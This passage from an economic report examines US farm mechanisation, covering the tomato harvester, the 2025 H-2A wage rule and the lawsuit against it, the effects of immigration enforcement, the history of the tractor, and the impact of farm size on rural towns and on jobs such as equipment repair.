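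The longest-running part of the case concerned the Hatch Act of 1887, which provides federal money for agricultural research. In 1987 the trial court ordered the university to set up a process to check that this money served all the groups the law was meant to help, giving priority to small family farmers. A lawyer for the university told the Los Angeles Times, in *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*, that such interference would politicise research, and predicted that the ruling would be overturned.

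In *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (1989), the California Court of Appeal reversed the trial court's order because the Hatch Act does not require the process the order imposed and never mentions small family farmers. The appeal court said that a courtroom was no place to debate national farm policy. It did not decide whether the harvester had harmed anyone, and the trial court had never found that Hatch Act money paid for harmful research. The order would have had limited reach in any case, because all federal funding made up only 3 per cent of the budget of the university's agricultural research station.

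FERN reports that the lawsuit led to funding for local food programmes and, later, for sustainable farming. If so, small farmers benefited despite losing the case, but the funding did not help pickers who had lost their jobs 20 years earlier.

### How far the comparison with robots goes

The tomato harvester shows how quickly farmers can mechanise when a working machine is available and labour suddenly becomes scarce. It is much weaker evidence that scarcity will produce a good picking robot. The Bracero programme ended for growers of fresh tomatoes too, but the harvester was too rough for their fruit. In 2012 Huffman still described most mechanical harvesters for fresh fruit and vegetables, apart from potatoes, as largely experimental.

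A bulk harvester also handles far more fruit than a selective robot. Huffman puts a modern tomato harvester at about $450,000 and up to 64 tonnes an hour. The two-armed apple robot in the American orchard tests could pick at most about 765 apples an hour, or roughly 150 kilograms if each weighs 200 grams, so the tomato machine is around 400 times as fast by weight. A slower robot can still pay if the fruit is expensive to pick by hand. Huffman puts the harvest cost of fresh strawberries at about $680 a tonne, compared with $31 for machine-harvested tomatoes in California. That cost difference of about 22 times helps a strawberry robot, but it is far too small to offset a 400-fold difference in speed.

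Hanna and Lorenzen avoided selective picking. Their tomatoes ripened together, so the machine could harvest every plant in one pass and sorters could remove any fruit that hadn't ripened with the rest. Breeders can't do the same for strawberry plants that growers value because they keep producing fruit for months.

The sorters may be the closest parallel to people who now supervise farm robots and correct their mistakes. They were needed because the harvester couldn't separate ripe tomatoes from green ones. About ten years after growers adopted the machine, it could do this itself, and most of the sorting jobs disappeared too.

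## Immigration enforcement and farm wages in the United States, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the federal government changed both the supply and the cost of foreign farm labour, as it had at the end of the Bracero programme, but this time its policies had opposing effects on growers' incentive to mechanise. Stricter immigration enforcement encourages growers to buy machines by making labour scarcer, while a lower minimum wage for guest workers makes labour cheaper and gives growers a reason to wait.

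### Who does the work

The Labor Department estimates that 42 per cent of farmworkers have no legal status, and the Congressional Research Service estimates that 16 per cent were on H-2A visas in 2024. Both figures appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order on Parties’ Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on H-2A wages. The 42 per cent comes from a survey of crop workers that excludes H-2A workers, so the two figures can't be added directly. If it holds for all farmworkers without H-2A visas, about 35 per cent of the workforce lacks legal status, and the two groups together make up roughly half.

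The H-2A share is growing. The Labor Department certified a record 398,258 positions in fiscal 2025, and the number has risen every year since 2012 (Wallace, 2026, *Trump’s farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year*). The American Farm Bureau Federation's *H-2A Program Usage Continues to Accelerate* counts more than 250,000 in the first half of fiscal 2026, a pace 17 per cent above the year before. The positions are seasonal, so they equal a smaller number of full-year jobs.

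Settled workers are getting older. A manager at Sierra Gold, the Yuba City tree nursery with the robotic potting line, told Hampton that the nursery used to hire local people, many of them immigrants with a lifetime of farm experience. Those workers are now retiring, and their American-born children don't plan to do farm work.

### How the H-2A wage works

An employer can hire H-2A workers only if the Labor Department certifies that too few other workers are available and that hiring foreigners won't lower the pay of similar workers in the United States. The employer must then pay the highest of four wages:

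H-2A minimum = highest of (adverse effect wage rate, prevailing wage, union-negotiated wage, federal or state minimum wage).

The adverse effect wage rate is usually the highest. For decades the Department of Labor set it at the average farm wage in each state or region, using the Department of Agriculture's Farm Labor Survey. The Department of Labor reasoned that paying guest workers less than the average would pull down other workers' pay. In 2025 the rate ranged from about $15 an hour in the south-east to $20 in California, according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *DOL Reduces Wages for H-2A Workers*.

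Employers have to provide housing and transport on top of the wage. Some pay less than they owe. Wallace reports that the department found violations, most often over pay, in 84 per cent of its investigations of H-2A employers between fiscal 2018 and 2023. The share among all H-2A employers may be lower, since investigators have reason to start with farms they suspect.

### Raids, a warning and a wage cut

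President Trump ordered stricter enforcement of immigration law on 20 January 2025. In June he paused raids on farms after the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, warned that farmers were uneasy, but reversed the decision within days, according to *The robots are coming to the Salad Bowl* (2026), a post on Legal Ruralism, a blog about law and rural life.

The Labor Department needed a new way to set the H-2A wage after the Department of Agriculture ended the Farm Labor Survey in August 2025, and it issued a rule on 2 October with immediate effect. In the rule, the department warned of "supply shock-induced food shortages" (Federal Register, 2025). It attributed this risk to foreign competition, an H-2A wage it considered too high, and a labour shortage made worse by stricter enforcement and the near end of illegal immigration.

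Legal Ruralism treats the warning as an admission that the crackdown was endangering the food supply. That is partly right, but the department also had a legal reason to describe an emergency. An agency must normally let the public comment before it changes a rule, and the department was arguing that the change was too urgent to wait for comments.

The rule changed the calculation in four ways. It replaced the farm survey with a general wage survey that covers farm labour contractors but not farms. It split H-2A jobs into two skill levels and set the lower one, which the department expected to cover 92 per cent of jobs, at the 17th percentile of pay, meaning that about five in six workers in the occupation earn more. It assigned jobs with mixed duties to whichever occupation took up most of the worker's time. Finally, it deducted the value of the free housing:

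hourly deduction = monthly rent for a four-bedroom home ÷ 4.345 weeks ÷ 8 workers ÷ 40 hours.

At a rent of $3,000 a month, a bed is worth about $86 a week and the deduction is $2.16 an hour. But the deduction applies to every hour worked, so someone who works 60 hours in a week loses about $129 for the same bed.

### Did California's rate fall to $13.45?

Legal Ruralism reports that the rate for unskilled H-2A workers in California fell from $19.97 to $13.45 an hour. But employers must pay the highest of four wages, including the state minimum wage, so the legal floor is above $13.45. Wallace gives it as $16.90, which is California's minimum wage.

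The $13.45 is probably the new formula's rate for entry-level jobs after the housing deduction, which is $1 to $3 an hour according to Mondaq's *DOL Issues Interim Final Rule Overhauling H-2A AEWRs*. Adding back the full $3 gives $16.45, which is still below the state minimum, so California's wage floor fell by $3.07, or 15 per cent, not by a third. The United Farm Workers union says the rule cut many workers' pay by up to $7 an hour, depending on the state (Cooper, 2026, *Court Rules H-2A Wage Cut Violated Federal Law*). That figure may also overstate the cut in states with high minimum wages.

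### How much pay did workers lose?

The Labor Department expected the rule to move $2.46 billion a year from workers to employers, or about $6,200 for each position certified in fiscal 2025. For someone working 45 hours a week for 26 weeks, that would be a loss of $5.28 an hour, well above the $3.07 loss in California. The department may have allowed for growth in the programme or for larger cuts elsewhere, or it may have left out state minimum wages.

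The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger labour standards, puts farmworkers' losses at $4.4 billion to $5.4 billion a year, according to Legal Ruralism. This total may be higher because it includes resident farmworkers, whose employers have less reason to pay the old rate once guest workers cost less. If the extra $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion fell on the 1.53 million people who worked for wages in agriculture in 2023, each would lose $1,270 to $1,920 a year, or about 3 to 5 per cent of full-time pay at the average farm wage.

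A loss of that size is possible, but only if resident workers' pay follows guest workers' pay fairly closely. The Bracero evidence is some reason to doubt this, since farm wages rose no faster in states that lost many braceros than in states that lost few. But that study measured the effect of guest workers leaving, and the effect of paying them less could be different.

Growers have a reasonable case that the old rate was too high for some jobs. It was an average wage, which is more than many workers earn, likely including beginners. H-2A workers also receive free housing, which most local workers don't. Western Growers' *DOL Issues Interim Final Rule Restructuring H-2A Wages* (2025) welcomed the rule as a check on "runaway H-2A wages".

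Many growers also can't pass higher costs on to buyers. Lynn Hamilton, an agribusiness researcher at California Polytechnic State University, found that the cost of complying with regulations rose 64 per cent for Californian lettuce growers between 2017 and 2024, mostly because of labour rules. Hamilton also found that the price growers received for lettuce rose by less than 1 per cent over the same period.

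### The farmworkers' lawsuit

The United Farm Workers, its foundation and 18 farmworkers sued over the rule in November 2025. In May 2026 Judge Kirk Sherriff declined to block it while the case continued, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown they would suffer irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Declines to Halt DOL Wage Cut for Seasonal Farmworkers* (2026). On 26 August he found the rule unlawful.

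Sherriff accepted that two skill levels could be reasonable, but he objected to calling the 17th percentile a market wage when 92 per cent of workers would receive it. The department took that percentile from the H-1B visa programme for skilled workers, which has four levels and places far fewer people in the lowest. He also found that the new survey would probably understate farm wages, because labour contractors typically pay less than farms do.

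The housing deduction failed partly because it applied only to H-2A workers. Employers must also house American workers who live too far away to go home each night, so the deduction made H-2A workers cheaper to hire than those Americans.

The rule on mixed duties could lower pay too. In 2024 the median wage was $17.10 an hour for hand packers and $27.62 for heavy-truck drivers. Someone who packs fruit three days a week and drives a truck for two would count as a packer for all five. A 2023 rule would have applied the driver's rate to every hour. The plaintiffs suggested paying each hour at the rate for the work done, which would average $21.31.

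Sherriff kept the rule in force because striking it down at once could have left the programme without wage rates. New rates are due by 30 December 2026, according to Envoy Global's *Federal Court Orders DOL to Replace H-2A Wage Methodology* (2026). Wallace reports that wages will return to the rates set under the Biden administration if the Labor Department misses that deadline. After the court sees the new rates, it will decide whether employers also owe back pay, which would cover only work since 2 September 2026, when the department notified them.

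### What the wage cut does to a machine's break-even point

The hypothetical machine in the opening section costs $70,000 a year and saves 20 hours of work per hectare. Excluding energy and supervision costs, the area it must cover each year to break even changes with the wage as follows.

| Wage the machine saves | Saving per hectare | Break-even area |
|---|---|---|
| $19.97 (California's old H-2A rate) | $399 | 175 ha |
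| $16.90 (the new floor) | $338 | 207 ha |
| $25.35 (overtime at the new floor) | $507 | 138 ha |

The wage cut raises the break-even area by 18 per cent. A farm with 190 hectares might put off buying the machine as a result, but the cut would not change the decision for one with 500. If housing, transport and other expenses add $5 an hour to the cost of labour, the break-even area rises from 140 hectares to 160, or 14 per cent.

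The break-even area also depends on how long the lower wage lasts. If it lasts for one year of the machine's six-year life and the old rate then returns, the average saving is $389 a hectare and the break-even area is 180 hectares, barely above the original figure.

Losing workers to raids could easily cost farms more than they save from the wage cut. A delay in an H-2A worker's arrival can cost a farm $300 to $400 a day, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *H-2A Use Reaches a Record, Delays Mean More than Ever*. The federation lobbies for farmers, but the figure is plausible at harvest, when fruit can spoil. The lower wage saves $30.70 per worker on a ten-hour day. If a worker who stays away because of a raid costs the farm $350 a day, about 9 missed days in every 100 would cancel that saving.

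Enforcement is the greater threat to farms that employ people without legal status, while the cut in H-2A wages mainly helps farms that already use the program. It does little for dairies, because H-2A covers only temporary or seasonal jobs and cows need milking all year.

That may change. The Economic Policy Institute's *Using FY 2027 appropriations to build a deportation-to-guestworker pipeline* describes a House funding bill that would open H-2A to year-round farm work. *The Dairy Industry Is Quietly Building a More Exploitable Workforce* (Moran, 2026) reports that legislators and administration officials have promised to expand the programme. Among the medium-sized American dairies described earlier, those with robots used about 3,100 fewer hours of paid labour a year. If guest workers cost $3 an hour less than current employees, the robots' saving in labour costs would fall by about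 $9,000 a year.

A farm that has already bought a machine is much less sensitive to wages. The owner can recover only the machine's resale value, so he or she compares the labour savings with just the $20,000 of yearly upkeep. At a wage of $16.90 an hour, the hypothetical machine is worth running on more than 59 hectares. A temporary labour shortage can therefore cause lasting job losses, because few owners will stop using their machines if cheap labour returns.

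### California's overtime law

California has phased in a law that entitles farmworkers to overtime pay after eight hours a day or 40 hours a week. At the state minimum wage, a 60-hour week used to cost $1,014 and now costs $1,183. An employer who cuts the week to 40 hours pays $676, so the worker earns a third less than before.

For a machine that replaces overtime hours, overtime law matters more than the H-2A wage cut. The hypothetical machine breaks even at 138 hectares when the labor it saves costs $25.35 an hour. A farm could also avoid paying the overtime premium by hiring a second crew, if it can find one.

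Several growers told Hampton that the law had led them to mechanise. Sierra Gold, where labour is about 60 per cent of input costs, used automation partly to make up for shorter working hours. Bruce Rominger, who bought the robotic tomato transplanter, said the law also favours conventional equipment, such as a larger tractor that pulls wider implements. Jeff Bitter, president of a marketing group for about 500 winegrape growers, said the law had made it more urgent to mechanise pruning and leaf-pulling.

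These growers are well placed to explain why they bought machines, but they can't separate the effect of the overtime law from that of other pressures. The state minimum wage has also risen faster than inflation since 2016. Wine sales and tomato prices have fallen, which would push growers to cut costs whatever the overtime rule. A better test would compare the same crops in states with and without such a law.

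### How farms have responded to enforcement

Farms' clearest response so far has been to hire more guest workers. A 17 per cent rise in H-2A positions over a full year would add about 68,000 jobs. If 42 per cent of the 1.53 million wage workers lack legal status and a tenth of them left, farms would lose about 64,000 people. But an H-2A job that lasts half a year replaces only half of a full-year worker's labour, so the added jobs would make up for roughly half of such a loss.

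Farmers show less sign of rushing to buy robots. The robot counts in earlier sections are tiny compared with the change in H-2A hiring. For example, only dozens of Deere's driverless units tilled fields in 2025. Carbon Robotics also laid off staff when a labour shortage should have been helping it sell laser weeders.

Investors are preparing for more demand for farm robots. Reservoir Farms, a non-profit incubator backed by John Deere and the berry company Driscoll's, opened on 40 acres in California's Salinas Valley in 2025 to give robotics companies workshops and test fields. According to Legal Ruralism, the Israeli company DailyRobotics planned to deploy strawberry harvesters in California from April 2026 and claimed they picked two to three times as fast as people. The strawberry robots in the field tests described earlier were several times slower than people, so growers would want the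 claim tested over a whole season.

The aftermath of a 2008 raid shows that losing workers doesn't necessarily lead to automation. Federal agents arrested 389 people in Postville, Iowa, a town of 2,500, and another 1,000 residents then left. The local meatpacking plant went bankrupt. According to Legal Ruralism, immigrants from Palau eventually replaced the lost workers. One meatpacking town is weak evidence about farms, but the same could plausibly happen wherever no machine can do the work.

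Diane Charlton, an economist at Montana State University, argues that automation's effect on workers depends on why farms automate. Machines displace workers when labor is plentiful, but when workers are already scarce, machines can keep a farm in business and make the remaining workers more productive, with few if any losing their jobs. This argument is convincing for farms with unfilled jobs, but less reassuring when deportation causes the shortage, because the people who lost their jobs have left and are not counted. The machines may also go to farms that are not short of workers. Guadalupe Gonzalez, the Napa crew leader, was disappointed by how little work there was in the 2025 winegrape harvest.

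### Other crops, smaller fields and imports

A grower who loses workers can also change crops, plant less or stop farming, so a robot is worth buying only if it is more profitable than these alternatives. Suppose a fruit grower earns $2,000 a hectare after costs of $28,000, including $12,000 for labour. If labour costs rise by 20 per cent, the grower loses $400 a hectare. If the same land could earn $1,000 a hectare under a crop that machines already harvest, a robot would have to increase the profit on fruit by more than $1,400 a hectare to be the better choice.

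Growers of annual vegetables can switch crops most easily. An orchard takes years to replace, so its owner may first stop harvesting the worst blocks or leave fruit that costs too much to pick. Growers used several of these options after the Bracero programme ended.

Buyers can import what American farms stop growing. Mexico is the obvious source for many vegetables and berries because it is close enough to supply them fresh. California grows nearly two-thirds of US vegetables, fruit and nuts, according to the California Attorney General's Office, so growers in other states would struggle to make up for a large fall in its output.

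For farmworkers in the United States, imports can be worse than automation. A machine that halves the labour needed for a crop leaves half the field jobs, along with work in packing and transport, while moving the crop to Mexico removes nearly all the US field jobs and creates new ones there. Imports also limit how far wages can rise during a labour shortage, because growers whose costs rise must still compete with foreign produce at the old price. Milk faces less foreign competition because it is heavy and spoils quickly, so automation is relatively more attractive to dairies than to berry farms.

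### Is there a labour shortage?

Economists usually define a shortage as employers wanting more workers than are available at the going wage. Employers should then bid wages up, unless something prevents it. The growth in real farm wages described in the opening section totals about 21 per cent over the decade to 2024, which fits a slowly tightening labour market better than a sudden crisis.

Growers say they can't find enough workers at wages they can afford. After the August ruling, the National Council of Agricultural Employers called high H-2A wages an "existential threat" (Western Ag Network, *Trump Administration's H-2A Farmworker Wage Rule Struck Down by Federal Judge*, 2026). A government lawyer defending the wage cut conceded in court that "there aren't enough Americans to take these jobs" (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DOL issues interim final rule on adverse effect wage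 rate*).

The United Farm Workers accuses the government of a "Deport and Replace" strategy that makes workers easier to exploit. In its complaint, the union argued that the rule deliberately transferred wealth from workers to employers (United Farm Workers, 2025). This position is compatible with the government lawyer's concession, since few Americans may want these jobs at $17 an hour and lowering the wage won't attract more of them.

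Sherriff found that the Labor Department had provided no evidence of a widespread shortage, and he called its reasoning economically irrational. H-2A has no cap, so farms that lost undocumented workers could have hired guest workers at the old rate. The number of H-2A jobs had quadrupled in a decade, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that farms could not afford the old wage. National farm income had also risen, from $127.8 billion in 2024 to $179.8 billion in 2025.

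The growth of H-2A is the strongest of these points because it shows what farms did at the old wage. The income figure is weaker because it covers all of agriculture, and a good year for cattle or maize doesn't help a lettuce grower. Sherriff judged the evidence in the rule, so his finding doesn't rule out serious shortages in particular crops or counties.

The best test of enforcement's effect on farm wages would be whether wages rose fastest where enforcement removed the most workers. That requires state or regional wage data, but the Farm Labor Survey, the only survey that collected such data from farms, ended in August 2025. The Labor Department is adding farms to its general wage survey, but the first results won't be available until 2027.

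## Tractors, farm size and rural towns in the United States since 1910

It will take years to see how immigration enforcement and new machines together change American farm employment, but there is a much longer record of the tractor's effects. Between 1910 and 1960, tractors replaced nearly all the draft animals on American farms and much of the work that went with them, although they still needed drivers and so weren't robots.

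### From horses to tractors

The first petrol tractors were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs, and they couldn't weed between rows of growing maize or cotton. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes the smaller models that followed. Henry Ford's mass-produced Fordson appeared in 1917, and the Farmall, the first tractor that could work among growing row crops, appeared in 1924. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made it practical to drive tractors between scattered fields.

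Many farmers kept horses for jobs that tractors did badly. In 1940, four out of five farms with a tractor also had horses or mules. The table shows the share of farms with a tractor, nationally and in two regions, and tractors' share of total pulling power on farms.

| Year | All US farms | North Dakota to Missouri | Kentucky to Mississippi | Share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | 8% | 0.5% | 11% |
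| 1930 | 14% | 27% | 2% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 45% | 4% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 72% | 19% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 88% | 47% | 97% |

Tractors also affected farmers who didn't own one. In 1915 horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres (38 million hectares), and by 1960 they needed only 5 million. The rest of that land could grow food to sell. Olmstead and Rhode think this almost certainly lowered farm prices, so farmers who still ploughed with mules earned less.

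### How much work the tractor saved

By 1944 tractors were saving about 1.7 billion hours of work a year compared with the period around 1920, according to government estimates that Olmstead and Rhode cite. Nearly half of this was time farmers no longer spent looking after animals.

Olmstead and Rhode estimated that growing the main field crops of 1959 with the methods of 1944 would have taken 3.67 billion more hours of work, 1.55 billion of them before the harvest. They credited the tractor with three quarters of the saving before harvest and none of the saving at harvest, where combines and cotton pickers also played a part. Adding the further fall in animal care brought the tractor's total saving to 1.74 billion hours.

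In total, tractors were therefore saving 3.44 billion hours a year by 1960, equivalent to 1.72 million workers at 2,000 hours each, or 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. This estimate is cautious, because farmworkers usually averaged 1,640 to 1,790 hours a year. With the shortest of those working years and Olmstead and Rhode's higher estimate of hours saved, the share rises to about 42 per cent. Even then, more than half the fall must have other causes. Cars and lorries, for example, saved another 1.5 billion hours a year by 1944.

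### Fewer farms, and larger ones

The number of American farms peaked at 6.8 million in 1935, according to *Town and Country* (Deller and Boyce, 2025). Olmstead and Rhode's figures imply about 3.9 million in 1960, and *A Time to Choose* (1981) gives 2.7 million for 1974. The number fell by about 20 per cent a decade from 1935 to 1960 and 24 per cent a decade from 1960 to 1974. Between 1982 and 2022 it fell by only about 4 per cent a decade, partly because the number of very small farms grew.

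Farm employment followed a different path and seems to have fallen faster after 1950 than before. Olmstead and Rhode's percentages imply 13.4 million workers in 1910 and 7.1 million in 1960. *A farmer shortage is forcing more automation in agriculture* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives 10 million "farmers" in 1950 and fewer than 4 million in 2000, which must include relatives and hired workers. Together, these figures suggest that employment fell by about 7 per cent a decade from 1910 to 1950, 29 per cent in the 1950s and at least 13 per cent a decade from 1960 to 2000.

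Farms had about two workers each throughout the first half of the 20th century, so fewer workers meant fewer farms. On that basis, Olmstead and Rhode calculate that without the tractor there would have been 956,000 more farms in 1960, and the average farm would have had 239 acres (97 hectares) instead of 297 (120 hectares).

A simple comparison cannot easily show whether tractors made farms larger or larger farms bought tractors, so Olmstead and Rhode used state figures from 1920 to 1959 to estimate both effects at once. Farm size had a clear effect on tractor buying, and tractors had a smaller but still significant effect on farm size. Surveys of farmers support this. In North and South Dakota, 44 per cent of tractor buyers took on more land, adding an average of 139 acres (56 hectares), when the average American farm had about 145 acres. Norwegian dairy farmers later did much the same when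 they bought milk quota to make full use of a robot.

### Push or pull?

People may have left farming because machines did their work or because cities paid better. Either cause would lead to more tractors and fewer farmers, so the totals alone can't show which was responsible, but wages and the timing of the changes give some clues.

In 1930 tractors already supplied 40 per cent of farms' pulling power, yet the number of farms kept rising until 1935. Cities had few jobs during those Depression years, and the farm population fell steeply only after 1940, once factories were hiring again. This suggests that the move off farms depended on jobs elsewhere as well as on machines.

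The gap between farm and industrial pay had been widening for decades. Walter Goldschmidt, an anthropologist who studied rural California in the 1940s, cites research showing that farm wages then bought no more than in 1910, while industrial workers' purchasing power had nearly doubled (*As You Sow*, 1978). Higher industrial pay gave workers a strong reason to leave farming, but demand for farm labour seems to have been weak too, probably because of both machines and the Depression. If better city jobs had been the only reason workers left, farmers should have had to raise real wages to keep them, and no lasting rise occurred.

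### What happened after the 1927 flood

The Mississippi flood of 1927 provides better evidence on whether losing workers leads farms to mechanise. The river broke its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles (67,000 square kilometres). Much of this was cotton country, where white planters depended on poorly paid Black workers and sharecroppers. Planters effectively controlled many of the relief camps. Guards beat people who tried to leave, and some camps withheld food from those who wouldn't work. Many Black families left the area for good.

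*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compared flooded counties with unflooded ones in the same state that had been similar before the 1927 flood. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones, which would take a county from 50 per cent Black to 43. The gap lasted until at least 1970. The number of white residents rose, so the total population changed little.

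After the 1927 Mississippi flood, planters first replaced the mules that had drowned. But by 1940, flooded counties had substantially more farm machinery than similar counties that had not flooded, and the value of their crops per resident had risen about 45 per cent more. Farm size increased gradually, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, when mechanical cotton pickers became available. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which did not flood in 1927, showed no similar pattern.

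The workers left before the machines came, so this is good evidence that a loss of labour can cause mechanisation. It is less certain how much of the difference in the 1960s still came from the flood. Hornbeck and Naidu had no county wage figures, so they could only infer that labour had become more expensive.

The planters don't seem to have gained from modernising. Land values didn't rise substantially right away, and planters had tried hard to keep their workers. Landowners also didn't benefit from a similar loss of workers after the Bracero programme ended. The Black families who left presumably gained from being able to leave, but they may not have been better off than before the flood.

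Machines could also push people out of farming. Tenant farming fell to 11 per cent of farms by 1974, and *A Time to Choose* attributes much of the fall to the mechanisation of crops such as cotton. Hornbeck and Naidu cite some studies that conclude the cotton picker displaced workers and others that conclude farmers adopted it because labour was scarce. Both probably happened at different times, with farmers first buying machines to replace workers who had left, and better machines then removing much of the remaining work.

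### How a change on farms reaches the town

According to *The community effects of industrialized farming* (Lobao and Stofferahn, 2008), a farm affects a town directly through the jobs it offers, the wages it pays and where it buys supplies. These determine the town's population and income, which affect its shops, its schools and the taxes it can raise.

Suppose 100 farm families each earn $60,000 a year and spend 40 per cent of it in the nearest town, a total of $2.4 million. If 50 families take over all the land, earn twice as much each and spend 30 per cent of it in town, farm income stays the same but local spending falls to $1.8 million. With 1.5 children per family, the number of farm pupils at the school falls from 150 to 75. When shops close, the town also loses the wages they paid, so the final loss is larger.

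Mechanisation also changes what farmers buy. Horses and their feed came mostly from farms, though not always from the farm that used them. Of the $2.2 billion that American farmers spent on tractors in 1955, half went on fuel and oil, about a third on new machines, and 18 per cent on repairs, the part most likely to support a local business. Olmstead and Rhode point out that tractor spending was only about 6 per cent of farm production and living expenses, so the change in what farmers bought probably mattered less to towns than the loss of families did.

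If the new owner lives elsewhere, rent and profit can leave the town too. A rise in land values helps local people only if they own land.

### Arvin and Dinuba

In 1944 Goldschmidt, then working for the US Department of Agriculture, studied two towns in California's San Joaquin Valley. Large farms surrounded Arvin, and family-sized commercial farms surrounded Dinuba. He wanted to know how a legal limit on farm acreage would affect rural communities. In each town, his team spent four weeks interviewing people in a tenth of the houses, and used tax records to measure trade. His findings first appeared in *Small business and community* (1946), a Senate committee report.

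The farms around the two towns produced crops and livestock of almost the same value, but the towns were very different.

| | Arvin (large farms) | Dinuba (smaller farms) |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 35 | 62 |
| Retail sales in a year | $2.5 million | $4.4 million |
| Breadwinners who were farm labourers | nearly two thirds | under a third |
| Schools | 1 elementary | 4 elementary, 1 high |
| Newspapers | 1 | 2 |

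Goldschmidt put Dinuba's retail sales 61 per cent above Arvin's, but his own figures give 73 per cent. He also found that Dinuba supported about 20 per cent more people for the same farm output. Sales per person must therefore have been about 44 per cent higher (1.73 ÷ 1.2), so population explains only part of the gap. People in Dinuba had a better average standard of living, and Arvin's large operators often lived elsewhere or went to the nearby city for recreation.

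Goldschmidt attributed the differences overwhelmingly to farm size. Hayes and Olmstead (1984) disagree in *Farm Size and Community Quality*, because the towns had developed in very different economic, demographic and geographic settings. Goldschmidt himself noted differences in the towns' ages, crops and irrigation. Over two thirds of Dinuba's farm output was fruit and grapes, while Arvin grew more cotton and vegetables. A newer town may also have fewer schools and clubs because it has had less time to establish them.

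Hayes and Olmstead accept that large farms may harm towns but think this comparison of two towns offers little support for the idea. They seem right, since two towns can differ in many ways besides farm size. A second study in 1977 found that the gap remained, but studying the same pair again couldn't show what had caused it.

### What later studies found

Lobao and Stofferahn reviewed 51 studies of industrialised farming, meaning very large farms or farms that rely on hired managers, hired workers or outside owners. They classed 57 per cent as finding mainly harmful effects on communities, 25 per cent as finding mixed effects and 18 per cent as finding no harm.

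The 57 per cent is a share of studies, not the probability that a large farm harms its town. The review gave each study equal weight, however large or careful it was, and included complaints about the smell of pig farms, which have little bearing on farm labour. Both reviewers had been expert witnesses in court cases over laws restricting corporate farming.

The results also depend on the method. Of the 27 studies that compared counties or other areas statistically, 44 per cent found mainly harmful effects, compared with 71 per cent of the other 24, which included case studies and surveys. Statistical comparisons cover more places but tend to focus on income and poverty, so they can miss effects on clubs, schools or local politics. In a few economic models, larger farms brought more total income into an area but fewer jobs.

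Deller and Boyce find that support for Goldschmidt's idea comes mostly from regions that depend heavily on farming, such as the Great Plains. Studies of rural America as a whole often find no direct link. They argue that farms now often depend on towns, rather than towns on farms. From 1996 to 2023, 84 per cent of the average farm household's income came from work and other sources off the farm, so many farms survive because a nearby town has jobs.

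### When hired workers live in the town

In places such as Salinas and the Central Valley, robots would mostly replace hired workers. The number of farms might hardly change, at least at first, but local spending could still fall because wages are more likely than a farm's other spending to end up in nearby shops.

For every $1,526 that Braga Fresh's laser weeder saved on hand weeding, the farm spent $274 on operators, fuel and transport. Even if all of that were local pay, it would replace only 18 per cent of the weeding wages. The rest paid for the machine or stayed with the farm, and the farm's share helps the town only if the owners spend or invest it there. The displaced weeders moved to other jobs on the farm, so they still earned wages.

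The effect on schools depends on which workers lose their jobs. Settled workers with children support a town in much the same way as small farmers do, and more than guest workers who live in employer housing for a season and send most of their pay home.

Automation could also make it harder for farmworkers to live in one place all year. Goldschmidt reported that in the 1940s only 60 per cent of the workers California's farms needed at the seasonal peak could get at least six months' work a year. Fruit-picking robots would reduce that peak. But weeding machines have arrived first, and they remove work that helps settled families earn money between harvests.

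Legal Ruralism reports an estimate that strawberry robots could eliminate nearly 30,000 farmworker jobs in California. At the peak staffing described earlier, that equals all the pickers on about 27,000 acres (11,000 hectares). The robots in the field tests were much too slow to replace that many workers, so the estimate is better read as a long-term possibility than a forecast.

Arvin is a warning about what might follow. Most of its breadwinners were already labourers with insecure incomes, and the town had fewer services than Dinuba. Removing their jobs would not have turned it into a town of independent farmers. But large farms aren't always the worse employers. According to older figures from Slate, small growers who used labour contractors spent more than half their labour budget on those contractors, compared with about a third for large growers. If farms stay large, the town's future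 depends more on whether the new work is local and who can get it.

### Who repairs the machines?

In December 2026, Rogelberg reported that farms were struggling to find mechanics. Matthew Larsgaard, who heads a farm equipment dealers' association in North Dakota, told her that finding and keeping qualified diesel technicians was his members' biggest problem every year. Repairs pile up at planting and harvest, when a broken machine costs the farmer most, and technicians can raise their rates because they are scarce.

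Rogelberg cites a government projection of only 4,500 more farm equipment mechanics between 2023 and 2033, an increase of 11 per cent. Even if former farmworkers took all of these jobs, the jobs would employ about 0.3 per cent of the 1.53 million people who worked in agriculture for a wage in 2023. Rogelberg also states, without giving a source, that 2.4 million farm jobs were vacant in 2024. This is hard to believe, because it is more than the total number of hired workers in the Census of Agriculture.

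Sandle (2026), in *Canada’s farms are turning to robotics for efficiency and the employment gap*, cites Ontario research that found growing demand for programming and data analysis as well as maintenance. Unlike a mechanic, who has to reach the machine, a programmer can live in another state.

Researchers at the University of California, Merced asked 10,856 people in Central Valley farming communities whether they would want to train for such jobs. Of these, 16.5 per cent were interested in farm technology training and 5.3 per cent in general agricultural courses (*Technology Revolution in Agriculture Needs Investment in Humans as Well as Machines*, 2026). Interest was especially strong among men aged 25 to 34 with a middle-school education, whom colleges often fail to reach.

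The researchers identify childcare, internet access and inflexible timetables as the main obstacles. People who said childcare would affect their return to study had about six times the odds of being interested in further education. But people already considering a course are more likely to have thought about who would look after their children, so this doesn't mean free childcare would multiply enrolment by six. The university's findings on parents are also inconsistent. In one place it reports that people with three or more dependants had more than twice the odds of interest of those without children, and in another that parents were less than half as likely to be interested.

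Training has started on a modest scale. AgTEC, which teaches practical farm technology skills, has more than 1,000 students in the Central Valley. In Salinas, the robotics incubator Reservoir Farms works with Hartnell College on retraining. A community organiser there supported the training but told Legal Ruralism's source that "not every displaced worker will become a robot mechanic". The UC Merced survey had encouraging results on people's willingness to learn, but it didn't measure how many jobs would be available to them.

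### The right to repair

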